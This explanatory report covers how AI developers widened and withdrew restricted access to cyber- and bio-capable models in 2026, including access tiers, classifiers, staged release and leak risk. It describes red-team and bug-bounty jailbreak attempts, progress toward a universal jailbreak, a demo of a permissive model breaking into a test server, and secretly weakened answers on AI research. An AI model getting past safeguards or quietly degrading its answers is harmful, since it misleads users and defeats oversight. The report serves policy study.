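# Widening and Withdrawing Restricted Access to Powerful AI Capabilities, and When the Change Is Fair

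## What is restricted access to an AI capability, and in what ways can it change?

Restricted access means that a developer makes an AI model, or one of its capabilities, available only to users it has approved. Under general availability, by contrast, any customer in a supported country can use the model without individual vetting. During 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, each limited some of their strongest systems to approved users, mainly because of what those systems can do in cybersecurity and biology. Such capabilities are dual-use, meaning that people can use them to protect or to harm. A model that finds a vulnerability (a software flaw that an attacker could exploit) can help a programmer fix it or a criminal break in, and both may type the same request.

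Developers seldom leave such a restriction unchanged. They let more people in, permit approved users to do more, remove some users' access, or switch a model off for everybody. Meanwhile, people make plans that depend on access. A hospital's security team that has rebuilt its work around a model may claim a legitimate expectation of keeping it. An expectation is legitimate in this sense when another party's words or conduct justify it, and that party may then owe something for disappointing it. The strength of such a claim depends partly on the kind of change.

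### Why a developer can take back a hosted model

Training an AI model produces a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Anyone with this file and a powerful enough computer can run the model. A developer who hosts a model keeps the file on its own servers, and customers send requests over the internet through a website or an API (an interface that lets their software send requests). An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download.

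In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) compared hosting a model with releasing its weights as the difference between providing software as a tool and providing it as information. Users of a hosted model can run it without getting the information needed to build another. The developer can therefore check who they are, set rules, watch for violations, cap the number of requests, and later remove a capability that turns out to be harmful. The developer loses these controls once it releases the model file. Anyone who has the file can copy it, pass it on, or retrain the model until its safeguards are gone. A safeguard is any measure that limits misuse of a model, including training, filters, monitoring and account checks. A developer that regrets an open-weight release can delete its own copy, but this doesn't stop the other copies from working.

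Holding back part of the information does not help much either. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Users could not produce any text unless they found a substitute for that code online, which gave them the whole system.

Even with a hosted model, the developer cannot take everything back. Cutting off a customer stops future requests, but the customer keeps whatever the model has already produced, which may include a working attack. Customers can also use a model's answers to train a competing model, a practice called distillation. And hosting protects a model only while its weights stay secret. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according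 to Solaiman (2023) in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

### One model with different safeguards

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began selling one underlying model under two names. Any customer could buy Claude Fable 5, but only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could get Claude Mythos 5. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word).

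The products differ mostly in their classifiers, which are separate automated systems that flag risky requests or answers and block or redirect them. When one of Fable 5's classifiers flags a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Sending a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it is called a fallback. Mythos 5 is the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a third version for selected biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones still on. A vaccine laboratory and a bank's security team could then use the same weights and each have a capability that the other lacks. For this reason, "access to a capability" is often a more precise term than "access to a model".

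How much an ordinary customer loses depends on their work. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions the model performed as well as Mythos 5. The successor models show a similar pattern. On a test of scientific research tasks in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the restricted version scored 75.3% and the public one 74.6%. But these averages are of little use to a security researcher, whose whole job may fall within the few percent of sessions that do involve a fallback. When Anthropic ran hacking evaluations on Fable 5, set to block flagged requests outright, the model made no progress on them.

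Classifiers also mistakenly block some harmless requests and miss some jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Customers of a hosted model can't easily tell what the developer has held back. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it deliberately weakened the model's help with building advanced AI without notifying users. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that Anthropic changed this to a visible refusal or fallback after an outcry.

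### How access widens

Much of the widening in 2026 happened through trusted access programs. These are ongoing schemes that give users capabilities the developer refuses to others, once those users prove who they are and what they do. An access tier is one level in such a program, with its own permitted uses and entry conditions. Access can widen in four ways.

- The developer approves more users. Roughly 50 partners had Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) extended the offer to about 150 more organizations.
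- Approved users may do more. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) replaced a single level of access with three tiers, and the middle one lets professional testing teams develop exploits, which are working methods of attack.
- People receive finished results without using the model directly. Under Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their own code and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they cannot give the model instructions of their own.
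- The price falls or the usage limits rise. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), while Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) set the price of the November model at $8 and $40, a cut of 68% in seven months.

General availability is the extreme case of the first way. The third differs from the others because it spreads the benefit of a capability while only a few keep direct control of the model. A lower price does not help an organization that the developer has not approved.

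### How developers withdraw access

- Suspension is a temporary stop for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company switched off Fable 5 for all users on June 12 and brought it back on July 1.
- Revocation is the removal of one user's access. Under the rules of the Cyber Verification Program, a member that serves its own customers through a product Anthropic has not approved can lose its place.
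- Narrowing is a cut in what approved or ordinary users may do. Fable 5 came back in July with a stricter classifier, which by Anthropic's own account flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.
- Exclusion shuts out a whole class of users. In June the US government used an export control, a legal limit on passing technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals, to bar foreigners from both models. The bar extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.
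- Retirement ends a model or a program for good. The nearest case among these programs in 2026 was a mild one: in October Anthropic moved the members of Project Glasswing, its first scheme for restricted access to Mythos, into the top tier of the newer program.

These forms overlap. The June order was an exclusion because it concerned only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality on the spot, so it suspended access for everyone. The return in July ended the suspension and narrowed the product on the same day.

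A developer can also withdraw access without announcing it, by raising the requirements for access. From December 15, 2026, the lowest tier of the Cyber Verification Program requires login methods that resist phishing and no longer accepts long-lived API keys, which programs use as passwords. A large company can probably adapt in an afternoon, but an unpaid maintainer of free software may take longer. Until the maintainer adapts, the effect is much like having access revoked.

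### GPT-2 and the first staged release

The practice has a short history that begins with open weights. On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), but withheld the full version. The company feared that people would use it for misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. It published a much smaller model instead, and in May it called this approach staged release, which meant releasing a family of models gradually, with pauses to study the effects of each stage.

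OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages in 2019: a model of 124 million parameters in February, one of 355 million in May, one of 774 million in August and the full model in November. It gave selected partners early access to the larger versions for research. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the release, explains that the pauses between stages allowed time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew.

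When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in the last stage, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases, and it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute, who study extremism, had shown that retraining could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies. Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the previous model. OpenAI cited this small increase as a reason for the release.

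The nine quiet months of staged release don't show whether the staging helped, because they would also be expected if the model had never been very dangerous. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but no one had yet published a model of the full size, so the delay depended partly on other people's restraint. Many specialists were unimpressed from the start. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative and said some suspected a bid for publicity. Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned the fanfare.

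### Structured access and the gradient of release

Shevlane later argued that GPT-2's release had been the wrong example to follow. Size is a crude control because a smaller model is worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and no stage could be reversed once the weights were public. Shevlane called this approach selective disclosure and contrasted it with structured access, a controlled interaction between user and system. Structured access needs use controls, which govern who may use the system and for what. It also needs modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from getting around the use controls by altering the model or building their own.

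An early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI hosted and opened only to approved users. OpenAI sorted their projects into uses it considered generally safe, uses it forbade, and uses it judged case by case. Most of the mechanisms for restricting access in 2026 were already present in basic form, as was the obvious criticism, which Shevlane discussed, that the arrangement centralizes power in the developer's hands.

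Solaiman reviewed releases from 2018 to 2022 and placed the options on a scale with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud or API, downloadable, and fully open. Systems toward the open end are easier for outsiders to audit and harder to control. At the middle levels, the developer can also add a gate, which limits access to selected users, though a gate on downloads is unreliable because approved users share the files. Solaiman found that developers had increasingly closed or limited their language models since GPT-2. The scale fits the cases of 2026 less well because it places each system by its original form of release. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same weights behind two different gates at once, and both gates closed three days after they opened.

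### The return of restricted release in 2026

Restricted release returned in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, this time for a capability that the developer had already demonstrated. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. In June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced that a new family of models would be limited to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. OpenAI objected in the same announcement to making such a process the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users. The news site 9to5Mac called the limit a shift from how the company had released earlier models. By then, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) had described selective access as a strategy that the leading laboratories were converging on.

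Access to GPT-2 could only widen, because each stage of its release was irreversible. The models of 2026 are hosted, and access to them has both widened and narrowed within weeks.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Project Glasswing and gives selected organizations Claude Mythos Preview. |
| June 2 | Anthropic extends the project to about 150 more organizations. |
| June 9 | Anthropic launches Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for approved users. |
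| June 12 | The US government applies export controls to both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone. |
| June 26 | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. OpenAI opens its limited preview of GPT-5.6. |
| June 30 | The government lifts the export controls. |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide, with a stricter classifier. |
| July 9 | Date that OpenAI set for the general release of GPT-5.6, according to 9to5Mac. |
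| August 21 | Anthropic lets business customers run code scans on Mythos 5 without direct use of the model. |
| October 6 | Anthropic divides its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers. |
| November 9 | Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 at a lower price. |
| December 15 | Stricter security conditions for the program's lowest tier are due to take effect. |

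## How does a developer decide that a restricted capability can go to more people?

Developers decide by judgment, weighing how dangerous the capability is, what it would add to the tools attackers already have, how well the safeguards hold, how soon rivals will catch up, and what defenders lose while they wait for access. Anthropic faced this question several times between April and November 2026, and its answer changed as its models and safeguards changed.

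### How dangerous is the capability?

Much of the public evidence on Mythos Preview comes from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute, a UK government testing body. The institute used two kinds of test. One was the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

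The other test is closer to a real break-in. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The simulated network was an easy target because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but the institute could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. But its performance was still rising when it reached the test's limit of 100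 million tokens, so an attacker who used more tokens might get further.

In mid-May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version completed the company-network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Ten attempts is a small sample, so the rise from three to six on the company-network attack could be partly luck. Still, anyone who set access rules in April based on the first results was relying on an outdated measurement five weeks later.

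Developers' policies sort such findings into levels. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two, High and Critical. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development. Anthropic has risk tiers in its Responsible Scaling Policy and in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

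Risk tiers leave much of the access question open. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any model the company had released. Anthropic placed the model in the lower risk category of its compliance framework but still limited the most sensitive of those capabilities to vetted users. A threshold can require a developer to add safeguards, but it doesn't determine whether 50 organizations or 5,000 should have the model.

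### What would misuse add to existing tools?

A dangerous capability is a weaker reason to restrict access if attackers can already get it elsewhere. The extra help a model gives is usually called uplift, which Anthropic describes as help toward serious harm that people could not have found in other sources, such as search engines.

By this measure, the evidence on Mythos Preview was mixed. It completed more than 85% of the institute's apprentice-level tasks, but GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3 scored in a similar range, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?*. Its lead was clearer in long sequences of actions. A skilled criminal who wanted help with one step would therefore have gained little by switching to Mythos Preview, while someone who could not string the steps together would have gained more.

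Speed also counts as uplift. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed vulnerability in the core of Windows. Organizations often take days or weeks to install a security update, and they are exposed until they do.

In biology, the relevant comparison is with specialized scientific software. Anthropic asked its models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The virus is a harmless carrier for gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. The Mythos-class models beat dedicated protein models without any training for the task. This suggests that they offer some help beyond what specialized software provides, though shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, and making a weapon would require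 much more.

The case for keeping a model restricted also weakens as the models that anyone can buy improve, even if the restricted model itself has not changed. Access to it then adds less to what people can already do.

### How strong are the safeguards?

In April, Anthropic said it would release Mythos-class models widely only after it had developed new safeguards. It planned to test them first on an upcoming Opus model, where a failure would do less damage.

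A good safeguard is strong, so that attackers cannot get around it, and precise, so that it leaves harmless requests alone. A developer in a hurry can achieve one by sacrificing the other. For example, a classifier that blocks every question about viruses will stop most would-be weapon makers, but it will also block harmless questions from most medical students.

It is hard to establish how strong a safeguard is. When testers fail to break one, how much that shows depends on their skill and the time they had. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards generally instead of for a single request. It aims to make them so slow and costly that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. This approach works only for a hosted model.

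### How long does the head start last, and what does waiting cost?

Restricting a capability gives defenders time to prepare, but how much time depends on how soon rivals have comparable models. On June 2, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that these companies could release them without safeguards against misuse.

The UK institute's measurements make that forecast plausible. In November 2025 it estimated that the cyber capabilities of leading models were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. At the faster rate, capabilities grow almost sixfold in a year. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then both "substantially exceeded" even that trend, though it was unclear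 whether the jump would last. With GPT-5.5, at least one competitor was evidently not far behind Anthropic.

Defenders lose their head start when attackers get the capability without safeguards. A rival that vets its own users shortens the head start only a little, but one that publishes the weights of an equally capable model ends it at once. Companies can also use competition to justify widening access too readily, since each can cite a rival's plans as its reason for opening up first.

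Meanwhile, each organization without access still has flaws that the model could have found. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, about a thousand times as many as it had given access by then.

Some teams lose more than others by waiting for access. Anthropic says models now find vulnerabilities so quickly that the bottleneck is verifying, disclosing and patching them. A team with a months-long backlog of unrepaired flaws gains little from finding more. A team that has engineers to spare or is about to ship new software loses more by waiting.

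### Project Glasswing grows from 50 organizations to 200

Anthropic began on April 7 with organizations whose software many others depend on. It named eleven outside partners: the cloud and software companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, bringing the total to roughly 50. Giving access to a few organizations can protect many people, because if Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, for example, everyone who installs the update benefits.

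Anthropic also paid for much of the work. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits for Mythos Preview and donated $4 million to open-source security organizations.

On June 2, Anthropic offered access to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries. They filled gaps in the original group, which had few members from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many were companies or nonprofits that maintain code that other organizations, including governments, rely on. Anthropic chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organization had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

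This way of choosing protects the most people for each organization admitted, which makes sense if every admission carries some risk. But it ignores need. A large bank can hire other help, while a small town's water utility may have no security staff and too few customers to qualify.

### How the risk of a leak grows with the number of users

Every organization with access is another place from which the capability can leak, for instance through a stolen password or a dishonest employee. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the risk grows as more organizations get access.

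Suppose that each organization has a 0.01% chance of leaking access in any given month, independently of the others. Such an organization would leak about once in 830 years. With N organizations over six months, there are 6N chances for a leak, so the probability of at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^(6N)

| Organizations | Chance of at least one leak in six months | Expected number of leaks |
|---|---|---|
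| 50 | 3% | 0.03 |
| 200 | 11% | 0.12 |
| 2,000 | 70% | 1.2 |
| 20,000 | over 99.9% | 12 |

A program the size of Glasswing after June would probably get through six months without a leak, but one ten times as large probably would not, even if every member were just as careful.

That is not yet a reason to stop at 200, because the calculation leaves out the benefit of each added defender. On these numbers, admitting one more organization for a month adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a leak, so it is worth doing if the organization's work with the model that month does more good than one ten-thousandth of the harm a leak would cause. If every leak does the same harm, this threshold stays the same however many organizations have already been admitted. But the benefit of the next member falls as the program grows, since a sensible developer admits the most valuable defenders first.

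The model also assumes that leaks are independent and equally likely at every company. But many companies use the same login providers and contractors, so one break-in could expose dozens of them at once. Later members may also have weaker security than the large companies that joined first.

Some leaks are worse than others. A developer can cancel a stolen password for a hosted model as soon as it notices the theft, but it can do nothing about copied weights. A leak also matters less if it happens shortly before a rival releases something similar.

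### Fable 5 goes to everyone

On June 2, when it expanded Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that general access would need highly robust safeguards, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them yet. On June 9, it released Fable 5 to the public and called its safeguards robust enough.

The two statements are hard to reconcile. The most likely explanation is that the earlier one referred to safeguards that were both strong and precise, while Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards that were strong but deliberately imprecise. Anthropic said at the launch that it had accepted overly broad filters so that it could release the model safely and soon.

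Several groups had tried to break the filters. A bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. Outside firms Anthropic engaged to attack the filters had not found one for long tasks either. Another partner sent the model single requests for help with planning cyberattacks, writing exploits and evading defenses. The model complied with none of them, even when the partner added one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

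Anthropic disclosed in the launch announcement that the UK AI Security Institute got further, making progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief initial testing window. This progress probably deserves more weight than the bounty's lack of results. A thousand hours is about half a year's work for one person, and a criminal gang or a hostile state can put in far more time. But the institute had not completed a jailbreak, and Anthropic was counting on spotting and stopping one in use.

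Anthropic required all traffic on Mythos-class models to be kept for 30 days, including business customers' traffic. With Fable 5.1, it exempted eligible customers from this requirement, ahead of a new system that stores the records in the customer's own cloud.

Computing capacity, as well as safety, limited the launch. Anthropic was unsure whether it had enough, so it planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions only until June 22 and charge for usage after that. The June suspension interrupted this plan.

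### What the safeguards cost legitimate users

The launch figure, under 5% of sessions with a fallback, does not measure how many harmless requests the classifiers caught or how much those requests mattered. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

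People who work with biology lost the most because Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months, which would have penalized everyone else.

A more precise filter was hard to build because good and bad projects can look the same. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. The blood pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom.

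Anthropic then rewrote the rules for which biology requests the classifier should block, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. On August 7, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in testing. Users could now expect help with lab results, symptoms, schoolwork and many clinical questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

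The improvement therefore went mostly to people who least needed the strongest model. An older model can probably explain a blood test well enough, but a drug researcher has more to gain from the newest one.

Anthropic also loosened its cybersecurity filters. With Fable 5.1, users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, partly because of a rule change. Anyone may now use the model to find software vulnerabilities, but requests to write exploits, run penetration tests (simulated attacks on a system) or search compiled programs for flaws still go to an Opus model. The ability to find vulnerabilities was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting Mythos Preview in April, and within six months the company let everyone use a stronger model for that purpose.

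The hidden limits on AI research affected far fewer people, an estimated 0.03% of traffic, but caused the loudest protest. Anthropic had disclosed them in a 319-page technical document. Critics objected most to the secrecy, because a researcher who doesn't know that an answer was deliberately weakened may draw wrong conclusions from it. Anthropic reversed course within about a day. It apologized for "the wrong tradeoff", as Goldman reported, and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

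### Giving defenders results without direct access

Anthropic opened Mythos 5 code scans to business customers in August, reasoning that the danger is greatest when a user can steer a model directly. Someone who receives only a finished product, such as a patch or a security alert, has much less opportunity to misuse the model.

The scanner is open to customers on the Enterprise plan and gives each flaw a category, a severity rating and a confidence rating. To carry out a suggested fix, the customer switches to models the organization already has, and a human must approve every patch.

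Anthropic also began working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products. A hospital's security team might then get an alert or a list of patches that the model produced in the background, but would have no way to ask the model to write an attack.

This arrangement reduces the harm of each leak, because a stolen login gives a thief only the scanner, which is much less useful for crime than a model that takes instructions. It also helps with the bottleneck in patching, since customers receive suggested repairs along with the problems found.

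The scanner's list of serious flaws is valuable to attackers too, and much of the world's important software is open source, so anyone can obtain the code. The scanner's safety therefore depends partly on customers scanning only their own code. Defenders also cannot ask the model to investigate a hunch during a live intrusion, or to prove that a suspected flaw is exploitable.

### The case for wide verified access from the start

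OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access in similar ways but disagree about how many people should qualify, and how soon. Anthropic began with a short list of institutions, while OpenAI has leaned toward letting in many verified defenders early. According to Axios, OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

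One argument for wider access is that thousands of companies, consultants and volunteers look after software that no central list would include, and a developer has no special insight into which of them matter most. A developer can reach far more people by checking identities and monitoring use than by choosing partners one by one. Early access also gives defenders time to learn the tools before attackers have them.

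However, a developer cannot tell from an identity check what someone will do next, and the leak calculation applies to honest users too.

Which side has the better case depends largely on uplift, meaning how much a new model improves on what anyone can already buy. If the improvement is slight, a leak does little harm and the case for broad access is much stronger. If it is large, the benefit of a few months of narrow access may outweigh the loss to everyone excluded. Both sides could cite Mythos Preview, which was about level with public models on simple isolated tasks but well ahead in the long simulated attack.

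The contrast is also less clear in practice. OpenAI at first gave only a small group access to GPT-5.6, at the government's request and under protest. Anthropic moved from partners it had picked toward a program that any qualifying security team can apply to.

### What the November 2026 pause covers

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI developers need to slow down enough to proceed safely. He described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken, including a pause on the general release of new frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Amodei wrote that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

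This pause is easy to confuse with other measures in the same essay. The six-week delay was in training, but Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, opened by describing it as a pause on the release of Anthropic's latest model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, distinguished the release pause from the training delay. Together, the articles describe four measures.

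| Measure | What Anthropic holds back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Until the misuse classifiers improve |
| Limited internal use | Full deployment of one frontier model inside the company | While Anthropic continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls |
| Training delay | Pretraining (the first, largest stage of training) of the next model | At least six weeks, and longer if progress by January is unsatisfactory |
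| Waiting period | Use of each frontier-advancing model for research on improving later models | 14 days after training, as an experiment |

Only the release pause concerns public access. As worded, it covers only new models, so customers keep the access they already had. Anthropic had made Fable 5.2 available to all users on November 9, three weeks before the essay appeared. The pause also covers only general release, so Anthropic can still offer a new model to vetted users during it.

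The reason Amodei gave fits how Anthropic had made these decisions since April. The classifiers Anthropic considered good enough for Fable 5.2 were not good enough for a more capable model, so the standard for opening a model to everyone rises with each generation. But the passage Johnson quotes includes no date or test for the improved classifiers, so a customer waiting for the next model cannot judge how close it is.

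## Who is let in, and how are they checked?

By late 2026, a security professional could apply online for less restricted models from Anthropic or OpenAI. At the lowest tiers, applicants mainly have to prove who they are, secure their accounts and describe their work. With rare exceptions, the higher tiers are open only to organizations, which have to do more to qualify.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

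This program is for people whose work Anthropic's safeguards block, such as testers who must confirm that a flaw is exploitable. Most programmers don't need it, because anyone can use Anthropic's public models to review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts. The October 2026 version has three tiers, each covering Anthropic's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. A red team attacks its own employer's or a client's systems, with permission, to find weak points.

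| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, attack detection, confirming reported flaws | Authorized penetration testing, imitating real attackers, developing exploits and attack tools | Authorized attack tests on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations only | Organizations only |
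| Typical members | Security teams, open-source maintainers, bug bounty hunters | Testing firms, in-house red teams | Testers of flight systems, power grids or interbank transfers |
| Security controls | Login with a second factor, API keys replaced weekly | Phishing-resistant login, weekly key replacement, company accounts and devices, limits on outbound traffic, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
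| Seats | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target decision time | Two days | Two weeks, though high demand has slowed reviews | None |

An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number. It must attest that it has the required security controls, so Anthropic relies at least partly on the organization's word.

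The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. An established testing firm needs one proof in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalog of known vulnerabilities. A small firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certifications in offensive security, and a recent contract, report or client reference.

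An in-house red team must document its employer's security program, for instance with a recognized security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must also name its leader, give its approximate size, show evidence of its skill, and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, so an entry in a public registry counts for more than a LinkedIn profile.

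Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they have authority to test systems such as power grids, and they must list what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Operating such a system does not qualify a company, and Anthropic recommends Defense Access for most infrastructure operators. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait.

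The two higher tiers also restrict who can use the access inside an organization. Only members of the team named in the application may join, and in Anthropic's developer console every administrator takes up a seat. If an organization exceeds its limit in the console, all its workspaces lose the program's access until it is back within the limit. The risk of a leak depends on the number of people with access as well as the number of organizations, so a cap of 25 people reduces that risk.

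Approval covers independent bug hunting and work on the member's own systems. A security firm that wants to use the models for clients needs a separate approval for each service, and the clients may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products in which customers prompt the model themselves. Some activities are banned at every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it fails) and election interference.

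### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched its program in February 2026 with an automated identity check for individuals. It also worked with a limited set of organizations on more permissive models. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the program would expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" and said it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

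Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this approach with Anthropic's short list of partners. But OpenAI also limited its most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, at first to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. The companies differed mainly in how they treated users outside these vetted groups.

| Stage (2026) | Standard tier for verified defenders | Most permissive tier |
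|---|---|---|
| February | Existing models with fewer refusals | More permissive models for a limited set of organizations |
| April | The same, for many more people | GPT-5.4-Cyber, which can also analyze compiled programs without their source code |
| May | GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals | GPT-5.5-Cyber, in preview for defenders of critical infrastructure |
| Late November | Daybreak Blue, with fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models | Daybreak Red, with fewer refusals on the newest general models as well, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber |

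A demonstration in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how much a user's access tier affects how GPT-5.5 responds. OpenAI asked the model for an exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The model refused under ordinary access and offered help with detecting the flaw. With trusted access, it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on.

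OpenAI then asked the models to run the exploit against a live target. GPT-5.5 refused even with trusted access, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack, broke into a test server and retrieved information about its operating system. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and had not tried to make it much more capable than GPT-5.5, so people in the top tier got similar capabilities with fewer limits on their use.

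The checks have become stricter since February. Individuals can apply only for Daybreak Blue. OpenAI requires them to be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, verify their identity and log in with extra security, including a physical security key. The key is a small device that a thief would have to steal along with any password. Existing members had until October 1 to meet the account requirements or lose access.

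Organizations may have to pass a "Know Your Business" check by Persona, an identity verification company, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. OpenAI then judges whether they are eligible and suitable. Daybreak Red requires single sign-on, which lets an employer control its staff's logins in one place. GPT-6 Cyber, the strongest specialized model, requires separate approval and by default accepts API requests only from approved network addresses.

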